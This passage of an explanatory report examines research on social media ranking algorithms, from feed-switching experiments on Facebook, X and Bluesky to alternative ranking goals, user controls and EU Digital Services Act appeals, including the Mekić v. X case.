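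The change had large effects on behaviour and exposure. People with the chronological feed spent much less time on both platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, but on Facebook they saw uncivil language and slurs less often. Yet Guess and colleagues detected no change in political attitudes, including affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the opposing one.

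In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (September 2024), Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues objected that the ranked feed in this comparison was not Facebook's normal one. Around the election, Meta had introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" changes, partly to make news from untrustworthy sources less visible, and Guess and colleagues had not reported them. Using other data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues estimated that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% from November 3, over roughly the last 50 days of the 90-day experiment.

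Guess and colleagues had reported that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. A rough calculation suggests that the emergency changes could explain part of this difference. If the chronological feed's share is set at 100, the ranked feed's share averaged 59.1. If the changes cut the ranked feed's share by 24% for 50 of the 90 days, they lowered its average by about 13%, so without them it would have been 59.1 ÷ 0.87, or about 68. The ranked feed's share would still have been lower than the chronological feed's, but by 32% instead of 41%. The two teams defined "untrustworthy" differently. Bagchi and colleagues also warn that a surge of election misinformation may have hidden part of the drop, so the changes may have had a larger effect than this calculation assumes.

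The original paper acknowledged that its results might have been different with another ranking system, which is a partial defence. Bagchi and colleagues consider this insufficient because the ranking changed while the experiment was running. The dispute also concerned Meta's role. According to University College Dublin, where one of the critics works, Meta funded the study and supplied 12 of its co-authors, though according to the study, the company had no right to approve it before publication. In *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer*, part of an exchange with two of the study's co-authors, critics wrote that none of the original publications had explicitly mentioned the emergency measures.

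The criticism weakens the findings about exposure more than those about belief. Replacing the ranked feed still changed what people saw without measurably changing their attitudes. But people in the comparison group had an unusually cautious ranked feed for more than half of the experiment. Facebook's ordinary ranking might have affected their views differently, and the experiment cannot test that.

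### Switching ranking on and off on X

Almost everyone in the Meta experiment had used a ranked feed for years before the researchers took it away. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) also tested the opposite change, switching people from a chronological feed to a ranked one. X lets users choose between the ranked For You feed and the chronological Following feed, so the researchers could run their experiment without the company's help.

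In July 2023 they asked active American users which feed they normally used, randomly assigned each person to one of the two, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. A total of 4,965 people completed the final survey. Of these, 1,206 had been using the chronological feed and 3,759 the ranked one. This produced two experiments, one on switching ranking on and one on switching it off:

| | Chronological before, chronological during | Chronological before, ranked during | Ranked before, ranked during | Ranked before, chronological during |
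|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares Republicans' policy priorities (average) | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Calls the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's president, Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Follows a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

The first two columns differ by four to seven percentage points, and each difference is statistically significant. The last two columns hardly differ. On the three questions about politics, people who had used the ranked feed for only seven weeks ended up close to those who had used it all along.

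Gauthier and colleagues combined all the questions about policy and current news into one index. Switching ranking on moved the index 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.21. If answers follow a bell curve, a shift of that size would take someone from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile. Switching ranking off also moved the index in a conservative direction, but only by 0.02, which was not significantly different from zero. If switching off had undone the effect of switching on, the index would have moved about 0.12 in the opposite direction.

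People changed their views on particular issues, but neither switch had a detectable effect on which party they identified with or on affective polarisation, meaning hostility to the other side. The estimates for these two outcomes were precise and very close to zero, so a small sample is unlikely to explain the result.

Ranking also made people more active. Engagement rose by 0.14 standard deviations among those who switched to For You and fell by 0.06 among those who left it, though the fall was not quite statistically significant.

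### What the ranked feed contained

To see what might have caused the shift, the researchers asked participants to install a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in both of their feeds. In total, 784 people ran it before the experiment and 599 afterwards. A language model then sorted the posts:

| Share of posts | Chronological feed | Ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 14.6% | 17.1% |
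| Liberal | 32.0% | 33.0% |
| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| From news outlets | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |

The largest political change in the ranked feed was that it had about 15 fewer posts from news outlets per 100. It also had six more from activists. The share of conservative posts rose more than the share of liberal ones, but liberal posts were still about twice as common in both feeds, partly because the sample contained more than twice as many Democrats as Republicans. The increase of two or three conservative posts per 100 looks too small to explain the change in attitudes by itself.

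The ranked feed also changed what Democrats saw more than what Republicans and independents saw, but Republicans and independents accounted for most of the shift in attitudes. Among Democrats, the conservative share of political posts rose from 5.4% in the chronological feed to 9.3% in the ranked one, yet their views barely moved. Among Republicans and independents, the share rose only from 52.4% to 54.2%. The sample was too small to test reliably whether the groups' attitudes shifted by different amounts. If the difference is real, a few more posts by conservative activists persuaded people who were already receptive and had little effect on others. Counting posts alone would have suggested that Democrats were the most affected group.

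### Why switching off might not undo switching on

Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the effect persists through the accounts people follow. After the experiment, they collected lists of the accounts that 2,387 participants followed. People who had switched to the ranked feed were more likely to follow conservative activists, by 0.18 standard deviations, but no more likely to follow liberal accounts or news outlets. People who had switched the other way had not significantly changed the kinds of accounts they followed.

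Suppose a user follows 20 accounts, none of them run by conservative activists. She switches to the ranked For You feed and follows three conservative activists it shows her. When she returns to the chronological feed, the ranking no longer suggests new accounts, but she still follows those three. They are only three of her 23 accounts, but if they post often, they may supply a quarter of what she sees.

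The researchers tested whether the new follows made a noticeable difference by comparing participants' chronological feeds at the end of the experiment, including the feeds of people who had been using For You. The share of posts by conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher in the chronological feeds of people who had switched to the ranked feed than in the feeds of those who had not. This is better evidence than the lists of accounts alone because it shows that the new follows noticeably changed the feeds. It does not prove that those posts changed anyone's opinions, since people may have followed the activists because their own views had already shifted.

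This mechanism could explain the Meta experiment's null result. By 2020, Facebook's ranking had had years to influence which pages users followed and which groups they joined, and a chronological feed would still have shown posts from them. On this reading, Guess and colleagues correctly found that removing ranking for three months changes little, but their result does not show that ranking had no effect when people first encountered it. Experiments in which people leave a platform entirely partly fit this pattern, because leaving also removes the accounts they follow. As Gauthier and colleagues note, one such experiment on Facebook in 2018 reduced political polarisation. Another, in 2020, reduced reported net votes for Trump, though the effect did not meet the threshold set in advance.

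The rival explanation is that the two groups on X differed before the experiment. The researchers randomly assigned people to a feed during the study, but not to the feed they had used before it. For You is the default, so people already using the chronological feed had chosen it. They were slightly older than the others, more likely to have a college degree (63% against 56%) and more likely to use X for serious news (73% against 68%). They may also have tended to react more strongly to a feed they did not choose.

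Gauthier and colleagues reweighted each group to resemble the other on the characteristics they could measure, and the results held. They also used each person's characteristics to predict which feed that person would have been using, and this prediction did not explain who changed their views. These checks make age or education an unlikely explanation, but the researchers acknowledge that they cannot rule out traits that nobody measured, such as a desire for control.

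A longer experiment could separate the two explanations. Researchers would switch ranking on for users with chronological feeds and, some weeks later, switch it off again for a random half of them. If that half kept its new views, this would show that the effect can persist in the same kind of person. If its views returned to where they started, the difference between the original groups would be the better explanation. Until someone runs this experiment, the finding that switching ranking on changed views is considerably firmer than either explanation of why switching it off did not.

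### Reordering hostile posts

Neither switch on X changed how people felt about the opposing party, but a more targeted change to the feed did. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues kept people on For You and changed the position of one kind of post (*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, 2024; published in Science in 2025).

The researchers recruited American Democrats and Republicans in July and August 2024, during the presidential campaign, and 1,256 completed the study. Political posts made up at least 5% of each participant's feed. A browser extension intercepted the feed and sent it to a language model, which checked political posts for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party's supporters, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. A post counted as hostile if it expressed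 at least four of the eight. Before the intervention, about one post in ten met this standard.

The extension left feeds unchanged for three days, then reordered some people's feeds for a week. In one experiment it moved hostile posts far down, which reduced exposure to them by 91% compared with a control group. In the other it inserted extra hostile posts that matched the person's own politics, which raised exposure by 23%. The researchers then asked people how warmly they felt towards the other party, from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm).

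| | Change in warmth towards the other party | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer hostile posts | +2.11 degrees | 0.15 to 4.06 |
| More hostile posts | −2.48 degrees | −4.79 to −0.17 |

Piccardi and colleagues compare these effects to about three years of the long-term rise in hostility between American parties. The comparison gives an idea of their size, but the final survey took place one day after the experiment ended, so the effects could have vanished within a week. People also reported less anger and sadness while scrolling through the calmer feed and more with the hostile one, but these emotional effects had disappeared by the final survey.

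Both confidence intervals nearly reach zero, so each result is weak evidence by itself. They are more convincing together because opposite changes to the feed had opposite effects. The effects were about equally large, even though the extension moved down an average of 85 hostile posts per person per day in the first experiment and added only 11 in the second. The intervals are wide enough that chance could explain this. Alternatively, the first few hostile posts of the day may matter most, or the inserted posts may have been more noticeable.

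It seems unlikely that the result came from participants guessing the experiment's purpose and giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Most (74%) noticed no effect on their experience of X, and others guessed at changes that had not happened.

These findings are compatible with Gauthier and colleagues' experiment, which found no change in affective polarisation. Moving from Following to For You changes many things at once, adding entertainment as well as activists, and some of these changes may cancel out. Piccardi and colleagues removed nearly all hostile posts. They showed that such posts can affect how people feel about their opponents, but not that X's own ranking makes those feelings worse than a chronological feed would. In their data, hostile posts did not get more engagement than other political posts, so an engagement-based ranking would not necessarily favour them.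 Milli and colleagues did find more hostility in Twitter's ranked feed, but they measured people's reactions to single tweets, not lasting attitudes.

### Platform, period and outcome

Besides the direction of the switch, the Meta and X studies differ in how much political content people saw. In an analysis of the Meta experiments, Cunningham (2023) reports that political content made up 14% of impressions on Facebook and 5% on Instagram among people who kept the ranked feed. On X, Gauthier and colleagues classified about half of the posts in both feeds as political. The definitions differ, but not by enough to explain the gap. Instagram's ranking has much less political content to rearrange than X's, so its total effect would be harder to detect even if each post were equally persuasive.

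The two studies also measured different outcomes. Party identity and feelings about the other party tend to change slowly, while views on a current investigation or a foreign leader can change within weeks. This alone does not explain why the results differed, because switching ranking off on X had no effect even on views about current news. It does mean that a finding of "no effect on polarisation" should not be reported as "no political effect". In the experiment on X, opinions changed while party loyalties stayed stable.

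The direction of the effect is the finding most likely to depend on the period studied. The evidence of a right-leaning advantage in exposure covers several years and two owners. Researchers found it on Twitter before Musk bought the company, again in February 2023, and again on X that summer. The evidence that ranking changed opinions comes from one experiment, mainly from the 1,206 participants who had been using the chronological feed. The experiment took place a year before Musk endorsed Trump, and X published a rewritten ranking system in January 2026, a month before the paper appeared. Walter Quattrociocchi, a data scientist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), argues that the ranking promotes whatever engages people, which happened to be conservative content in this setting. Elsewhere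 it could push opinion the other way.

Political scientist Kevin Munger argues in *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?* that one-off field experiments are less useful for studying online behaviour than he once thought, because platforms change so quickly that the results soon go out of date. That is a good reason not to treat 0.12 standard deviations as a constant. But the mechanism, in which people follow an account and then keep seeing its posts, does not depend on the details of X's code in 2023, so it may persist even if that figure changes.

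All these experiments on beliefs changed the feeds of individual users while everyone around them kept their usual ones, so they would miss any effect that works through other people. If ranking leads politicians to write angrier posts, or journalists to cover topics that do well on X, the treatment and control groups both experience the result, and comparing them will not reveal it. The total political effect of ranked feeds could therefore be larger than these experiments measured, or smaller if friends and news coverage counteract what people see online.

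The type of intervention a study tests also affects how useful its results are to anyone who wants to change a feed. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) argues that many studies produce findings too broad for engineers and regulators to act on directly. Gauthier and colleagues' comparison has this limitation because the two feeds differ in their mix of news, activists' posts, entertainment and posts from strangers, and the result does not show which of these X would need to adjust. Piccardi and colleagues changed how one kind of post was ranked and left the rest of X's ranking alone, so an engineer could copy the change.

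## What happens when the ranking goal is changed

A company can change what raises a post's score, rather than move one kind of post as Piccardi and colleagues did. It can add predictions of something other than engagement to the weighted sum, or let users set part of the score.

### Survey answers and quality scores

The simplest change keeps the engagement score and adds two terms:

score = engagement score + a × predicted survey answer + b × quality

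The survey answer is one viewer's opinion of one post, such as whether it was worth her time. A post's quality score is the same for every viewer and might come from paid raters or from a model trained to recognise clickbait. The company chooses the weights a and b.

With X's August weights, post A scored 0.15 and post B scored 0.11. Suppose a model predicts a 30% chance that the viewer would call A worth her time and a 60% chance for B. If the weight a is 0.2 and the company leaves out quality, A scores 0.15 + 0.06 = 0.21 and B scores 0.11 + 0.12 = 0.23, so B now ranks first.

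*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reported on the workshop of 18 experts that Milli and colleagues cited. Five of the seven platforms represented already used surveys about individual posts. One platform said that its predicted survey answers typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with the real ones, so they explained only about 4% of the variation. Such predictions are too weak to reveal much about one person's view of one post, but they may still improve the average feed. When Facebook used predicted "worth your time" answers to rank political posts in a 15-day test in 2020, views of misinformation fell by 12%.

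Adding quality terms to a ranking formula can reduce engagement at first and increase it later. When YouTube lowered the scores of "trashy" or tabloid-style videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and risen above that of a comparison group. Facebook removed some quality terms, including the one for clickbait, from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month those users had about 0.4% more impressions, but after two years they were less active than other users. A two-week test of either change would probably have led to the wrong choice.

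The evidence that survey answers improve retention is weaker. Several platforms told the workshop that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention, but Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence. Meta has since published some. Facebook asks randomly chosen viewers of Reels, its short videos, to rate from 1 to 5 how closely a video fits their interests, according to PPC Land's *Meta shifts Facebook Reels beyond engagement metrics with new user survey model* (2026). A model predicts how everyone else would answer. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) reports that using the model raised engagement, retention and satisfaction.

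*Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) introduced a survey measure that was better than engagement at predicting whether people would return the next day. Adding it to the last stage of a social media platform's ranking improved retention, engagement and content quality in a 14-day experiment. The lack of an early loss is encouraging, but the YouTube and Facebook results reversed only after the second week, so this experiment could have missed a similar reversal.

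### Approval from people who usually disagree

GroupLens predicted that Ruth would like an article if people who usually agreed with her had liked it. Bridging instead favours posts that people approve of even though they usually disagree with each other. Platforms use various methods, but a simple formula for two groups shows the idea:

bridging score = share of group 1 that approves × share of group 2 that approves

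Suppose Ana and Ben usually agree with each other, as do Carla and Dev, but the two pairs rarely agree.

| Post | Ana | Ben | Carla | Dev | Total reactions | Bridging score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Carla and Dev's party | Like | Like | Angry reply | Angry reply | 4 | 1 × 0 = 0 |
| Free swimming lessons | Like | Like | Like | – | 3 | 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 |
| Plan to repair a road | Like | – | Like | – | 2 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 |

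The attack ranks first when posts are ranked by number of reactions and last when they are ranked by bridging. The bridging formula would also give zero to a post about a problem that only Carla and Dev face, if Ana and Ben ignored it. A platform that used bridging alone could therefore hide posts that matter a great deal to one group.

X's Community Notes system uses a form of bridging to decide which notes to show. In 2022, Twitter's researchers found that notes supported by people who usually disagreed were rated more helpful and were better at correcting false information. An internal Facebook study from 2020 found that comments with a politically mixed audience tended to be much higher in quality than those that only one side engaged with.

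Bridging can also distort users' picture of what others think. *Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning* describes four experiments with 7,295 people on a simulated platform. Engagement-based feeds made participants overestimate how normal it was to post moral and emotional political content that favoured their own side. A bridging feed contained less of this content, but participants who saw that feed underestimated how common some of the content was.

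### Five new rankings on three platforms

The largest field test of such ideas is Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. A browser extension changed what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X on their computers between September 2024 and February 2025. The researchers randomly assigned each person to the platforms' normal ranking or one of five alternatives:

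- One moved up posts and comments that a classifier rated as compassionate, curious or well reasoned.
- Another did the same and also moved down insults, moral outrage and similar content.
- "Diverse Approval" replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both average Democrats and average Republicans to find valuable.
- "Challenging Stereotypes" added posts in which, for example, a liberal takes a typically conservative position.
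- "Add News" inserted articles from 95 credible news sources with a range of political views.

On average, the five alternatives reduced affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other shrank by 1.5 degrees on a 100-point scale, partly because they felt cooler towards their own. Two of the five, Add News (0.044) and the version that also moved outrage down (0.042), had statistically significant effects individually.

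Diverse Approval, the closest of the five to the formula above, did not significantly reduce polarisation, and people assigned to it spent less time on X. The experiment therefore supports changing the ranking more than it supports bridging in the strict sense.

Averaged across the five changes, active use fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 on X. Any change to a ranking that already maximised time spent should have reduced it, so X's ranking apparently did not maximise it. People also reported slightly worse experiences (−0.038 standard deviations), mainly because of Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. Stray and colleagues suggest that these two may have replaced posts people valued with unpleasant news or unwelcome opinions.

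The effect on polarisation was small, and seven of the ten main outcomes, including empathy and news knowledge, did not change significantly. The extension did not work on phones and gave creators no reason to adapt, so the researchers expect a larger effect if a platform changed everyone's feed. That is plausible, but creators could also adapt by finding ways to exploit the new ranking.

### Limiting the most frequent posters

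Bluesky is a social network that lets outsiders build feeds, so researchers there do not have to work on top of a company's ranking. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* describes an experiment with 2,000 American Democrats and Republicans over the eight weeks around the 2024 election. William Brady and colleagues randomly assigned each person an engagement-based feed, a chronological feed or a new one they called "diversified extremity", which was meant to stop a few extreme users from dominating.

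The new feed first scored posts by predicted engagement. For posts on politics and social issues, it then lowered the score if the post was toxic or its author had posted more than five times in 24 hours, and raised it if the post was constructive. In a pilot version, the researchers multiplied the logarithm of a post's likes by a number between 0.965, for an entirely toxic post, and 1.02, for an entirely constructive one. These small adjustments were enough for a constructive post with 700 likes, which scored 6.68, to rank above a toxic post with 1,000 likes, which scored 6.67, despite having 30% fewer likes.

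According to Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026), people with the engagement feed saw nearly 80% more moral outrage and 57.3% more political posts after the election than people with the chronological feed. They also overestimated how much people in their network disliked the other party.

The diversified feed contained less toxicity and outrage than the engagement feed, and its users said after the election that they enjoyed Bluesky more. The difference in content was modest. According to a summary of *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, the resulting paper in Nature, the diversified feed reduced moral, emotional and group-related content by about 6 to 7% but did not significantly reduce perceived hostility between the parties.

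Brady told Kellogg Insight that the team had made no "top-down decision about content itself" and had only reduced the influence of extreme users. But the formula also used a classifier to identify toxic and constructive content, so the experiment can't show how much of the effect came from limiting frequent posters. The result on enjoyment may not hold on larger platforms, because the researchers built the engagement feed themselves, and a company with years of data and testing would probably have built one that people enjoyed more.

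The chronological feed also showed people less contentious content than the engagement feed. One objection to using it is that it rewards frequent posting, but a penalty like the one on Bluesky, or a limit on posts per author, could fix this without predicting engagement.

The drop in use is harder to fix. According to Cunningham and colleagues, switching people to a chronological feed in the 2020 Meta experiments reduced time spent by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. Users in Twitter's long-running chronological group had about 38% fewer impressions a day than those with the ranked feed.

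### Values chosen by the user

In all these experiments, researchers or companies decided what to favour. Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, let users decide. A language model labels each post for the 19 values that Epstein and colleagues used in their study of X, such as caring, achievement and tradition. Each user gives the values positive or negative weights, and the score becomes:

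score = Σ (user's weight for a value × how strongly the post expresses it)

A user who gives caring a weight of 1 and achievement a weight of −1 would see a post about helping a sick neighbour ranked above one boasting about a promotion.

The researchers tested this on participants' own X feeds in two experiments, with 141 and 250 people. In the first, the weights came from a questionnaire about each person's values. In the second, people adjusted the weights themselves and watched the feed change. Participants then saw the new ranking next to X's, without labels, and had to say which was which. They could tell the two apart, but less easily when the ranking combined more values.

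In 188 of the reordered feeds, the order of posts was almost unrelated to X's order. The average correlation was 0.06 on Kendall's τ, which compares every pair of posts. This means about 53% of pairs were in the same order in both feeds and 47% were reversed.

This confirms that the controls have a visible effect, but not that people would be happier with the result. Someone can correctly recognise a feed full of posts about caring and still find it dull. X's ranking also reflects information that the values leave out, such as whether the user follows football.

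### Compass and written preferences

*Compass* (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026) is a browser extension for YouTube Shorts that tries to steer YouTube's recommender without replacing it. A user writes what she wants to see more of or avoid, for example "scientific fun facts", and a language model turns this into a more detailed description. While she scrolls, the extension asks her about videos that may or may not match, and suggests new preferences based on her behaviour.

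If fewer than 6% of a user's videos over 48 hours match something she asked for, Compass searches for matching videos, then plays and likes them in a background tab. This is effectively false engagement, meant to make YouTube recommend what she requested in words. If this doesn't work quickly enough, Compass inserts videos directly into her feed. It also removes videos that match her "avoid" list.

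For ten days, eight people used Compass and seven used a simpler version for comparison. The simpler version also accepted written preferences, but it acted on a request for more of something only when the user created the request or pressed a button.

| | Compass | Simpler version |
|---|---|---|
| Videos matching a "see more" request | 49.3% | 20.3% |
| Watch time spent on those videos | 58.7% | 21.0% |
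| Changes to existing preferences, per person | 11.5 | 0.14 |

Compass did not do significantly better on "avoid" requests, which is unsurprising because both versions removed matching videos. The study had only 15 participants, recruited partly through personal connections and paid $80 each, so the exact percentages mean little, but the differences are large. One person with the simpler version forgot it existed. The main problem seems to have been getting people to keep using their preferences, and asking them to write those preferences down once did not solve it.

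### The controls platforms offer

Most platforms have long had buttons for rejecting individual posts. Meta's *User Control* lists "Not interested" and an X that hides a post and trains the system to show fewer like it. Newer controls apply to whole topics. RTTNews' *Instagram Rolls Out New "Your Algorithm" Controls For U.S. Reels Users* describes a panel where people can add or remove topics and see sample videos for each. On Threads, Meta's text-based network, users can address a public post to "Dear Algo", and the request lasts three days, according to PPC Land's *Meta lets Threads users boss the algorithm around for three days*.

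On October 13, 2026, Facebook introduced a chatbot prompt that lets users add or remove interests in their own words (Hutchinson, 2026, *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*). A large language model interprets the request, and Meta says recommendations can change within the same session. Meta also says it combines requests with its existing signals, which leaves open what happens when a user's later behavior conflicts with their request.

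*You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?* (Trattner, 2026) gives the example of someone who spends two weeks reading about an illness while a friend is being tested for it. The tests turn out well, but her feed may keep showing her videos about the illness. She could now ask Facebook to stop. Suppose, with invented numbers, that her request takes 0.10 off the score of every video about the illness, and that each one she watches to the end adds 0.03 to the scores of later ones. After four videos, her viewing has added 0.12, which outweighs her request even though she never withdrew it.

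A recommender is sometimes right to let what users read override their settings, because people change their minds without updating them. Trattner, who researches news recommenders, would let a vague request such as "show less" adapt in this way. But he argues that if a user pauses a topic for a month, the pause should last a month even if she reads one related article. He also wants platforms to explain what they will show instead.

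Outsiders could test whether a request to see less of a topic has a lasting effect by making it from some accounts but not from otherwise identical ones, then giving all of them the same viewing behaviour and checking whether the topic returns. One audit already uses cloned accounts to test TikTok's older controls. Barua and colleagues cite earlier research that found negative feedback had limited impact on YouTube. Meta's description of how quickly Facebook responds is not evidence that the effect lasts.

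### Low use, gaming and the choice of values

Few people use controls of any kind. Most platforms at the 2024 workshop said that at most a few percent of their users changed ranking settings other than by following accounts. According to an internal Meta document from 2021, 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to turn the setting on, but 35% left them hidden when hiding was the default. Laws that require platforms to offer an alternative feed will therefore probably have little effect on most users if the ranked feed remains the default.

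Writing a request in ordinary language is easier than searching through menus, but workshop participants doubted that people who rarely press a button would write full sentences. Prompting people may help. One platform increased the use of its controls as much as tenfold, and Compass owed much of its success to asking people questions while they scrolled.

Controls can also help people who never use them. Facebook found in 2022 that people used negative reactions only about 0.5% as often as positive ones, but it trained a model on signals such as hidden posts to predict what each user would dislike. Using the model in ranking raised "worth your time" ratings by 3.3% and reduced viral inflammatory content by 8 to 10%.

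Any new goal gives people something new to exploit. Cunningham and colleagues note that users sometimes report or block posts to make them less visible to others, and that platforms respond by limiting the effect of these signals. Surveys are harder to manipulate because the platform chooses at random whom to ask. To fool a bridging system, a group would need accounts that convincingly belong to both sides, which takes more work than buying likes. Classifiers for constructive posts may be easier to fool, since someone can express contempt in polite language. The Bluesky researchers anticipated this and checked for toxicity before looking for constructiveness. None of these defences is complete, but engagement can be manipulated too, so it is more useful to compare how much harm a successful manipulator can do under each goal.

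The objection that someone must choose the values is harder to answer. Arcamona and colleagues note that people disagree about what counts as expertise or quality, and that a platform ranking posts by sentiment could face accusations of manipulating users' emotions. Using a survey still involves choosing what to ask, and workshop participants said someone could look for an innocuous question to justify a more controversial demotion. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues reply that ranking by engagement already favours certain values, such as enjoyment and novelty, without anyone having to defend them.

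Letting each user choose avoids imposing one company's values on everyone, but it doesn't prevent harm to other people. A user may prefer a feed full of attacks on her opponents. Arcamona and colleagues warn that more individual control could also fragment what people see. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge that a platform or government could use the same method to force its values on a population. Publishing the weights would let people see and dispute the choice of values, but they would still need a way to make the company change it.

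## Accountability for a decision about one post

Users can already make a platform reconsider a decision about a particular post or account. The procedure resembles a court case, with an identifiable decision, a rule behind it and a person it affects. That person gets reasons, can appeal, and gets a correction if the appeal succeeds.

A photographer in Czechia used this procedure in December 2025. Facebook had removed an artistic nude under its policy on adult nudity, although the nipples were blurred as the policy requires. The photographer took the dispute to Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that reviews platforms' decisions. It disagreed with Facebook and recommended restoring the picture for adults only. Facebook restored it in March 2026, according to Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026).

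### Reasons, complaints and outside review

In the European Union, Article 17 of the Digital Services Act requires a platform that restricts a post because it considers the post illegal or contrary to its terms to send the author a "statement of reasons". Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment* reproduces the article, which covers demotion as well as removal. The platform must tell the author what the restriction is, which facts and which rule it relied on, whether it used software, and how to challenge the decision. It must send the statement by the day the restriction starts. The requirement does not apply to deceptive high-volume commercial content.

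Article 20 gives the author at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge. Someone who reported a post can also complain if the platform left it up. Platforms may not let software alone decide these complaints.

Under Article 21, users can take the dispute to a certified body outside the company. They pay nothing or a small fee, and the platform covers the rest. The platform must cooperate in good faith but does not have to follow the body's decision. Users can also go to court.

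### How often users appeal and win

Users appealed to platforms against 165 million decisions in the DSA's first two years, and platforms reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). For the second half of 2025, Maynard, in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, added up what the largest platforms reported:

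| Who decided | Disputes decided | Decided against the platform |
|---|---|---|
| The platform (Article 20) | 45.3 million | 39.1% |
| An outside body (Article 21) | 7,770 | 85.5% |

The first row leaves out Google Search, which reported 17.8 million complaints but no outcomes. Reversal rates differ widely between companies. YouTube reversed 9.6% of the decisions users complained about, TikTok 46.2% and the online shop SHEIN 93.5%.

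Neither percentage in the table is an overall error rate, because people are more likely to appeal when they think a decision was wrong. Appeals therefore probably contain more mistakes than a random sample of decisions would. The 85.5% is also hard to interpret because the outside body usually decides for the user by default when a platform doesn't hand over the disputed post. Appeals Centre Europe ruled against platforms in 88% of its roughly 10,300 decisions in the year to March 2026, but 7,378 of those were defaults. It ruled against the platform in 59% of the 2,907 cases where its staff saw the post.

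A user who wins a dispute may still get nothing, because the platform may not follow the recommendation. Eder, Russo and colleagues report in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* that in nearly 90% of cases, TikTok ended up treating content as User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin, had recommended. Meta's platforms did so in about 13%. Some of the article's authors work for User Rights, so they have an interest in platforms complying.

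Appeals also take time, an average of 65 days at Appeals Centre Europe. If a platform restores a post about a football match two months later, few people will still want to read it.

### How often platforms report demotion

Platforms must also send their statements of reasons, without personal data, to a public database. In September 2026, the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* counted 3.8 billion statements from the previous 180 days. Demotion was not among the three most common restrictions, which were disabling access, removal and "other".

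*Automated Transparency* (Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues, 2024) found that demotion made up only 0.08% of visibility restrictions in the database's early months, and that Facebook reported nearly all of it. But this figure greatly understates how often platforms reduced reach. Platforms labelled another 8% of the restrictions "other". They explained about half of those by saying that a video was not eligible for the For You feed, and another 38% as "limited distribution". Together, these two groups make up about 7% of all visibility restrictions, nearly 90 times the share labelled as demotion.

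Many decisions never reach the database. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares it with the platforms' own reports for the second half of 2025. X reported taking 20.87 million actions on its own initiative over breaches of its rules but filed no statements for them. YouTube reported 29.95 million such actions, not counting advertisements, and filed about 170,000 statements. Outsiders therefore can't use the database to count demotions on X. A post's author may still have received an explanation, because platforms notify authors separately.

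The reasons platforms give are often vague. Tessa, Shahi and colleagues (2026), in *When Transparency Falls Short*, analysed 1.58 billion statements from March to October 2024 and found that platforms frequently filled required fields with generic values and rarely used the optional ones. On one day in September 2024, for example, Facebook acted against an unusually large number of accounts and cited a section of Meta's terms that covers what people may share and do on its products, so a user given that reason could hardly tell what to dispute.

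### Mekić v. X

In October 2023, Danny Mekić, a Dutch legal academic with about 20,000 followers on X, posted about criticism of an EU proposal to scan private chats for child abuse material. X's software flagged the post as possibly linked to child sexual exploitation and reduced the visibility of his whole account. X stopped suggesting his name when people tried to mention him, and his posts disappeared from search results and from the timelines of people who didn't follow him. He learned about the restriction from other users.

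X sent him no notice. When he asked what had happened, he got an automated reply. In January 2024, after he had sued, X's lawyers told him which post had triggered the restriction and that X had lifted it.

In July 2024 the Court of Amsterdam (2024) found that X had breached Article 17. X argued that the article covers restrictions on specific posts, not on accounts. The judge answered that reducing the visibility of an entire account also reduces the visibility of each post in it. X also argued that explaining every restriction would be disproportionate on such a large platform, but the judge pointed out that the DSA requires more of large platforms.

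Mekić also won on contract law, because he paid for a subscription. X's terms allowed it to withdraw paid features at any time and for any reason, which the judge considered unfair to consumers. The Court of Amsterdam awarded him $1.87, the subscription fee for the days of the restriction, and ordered X to give him a working contact point. It refused to formally declare the Article 17 breach or order a new statement of reasons, since he now knew why X had restricted him.

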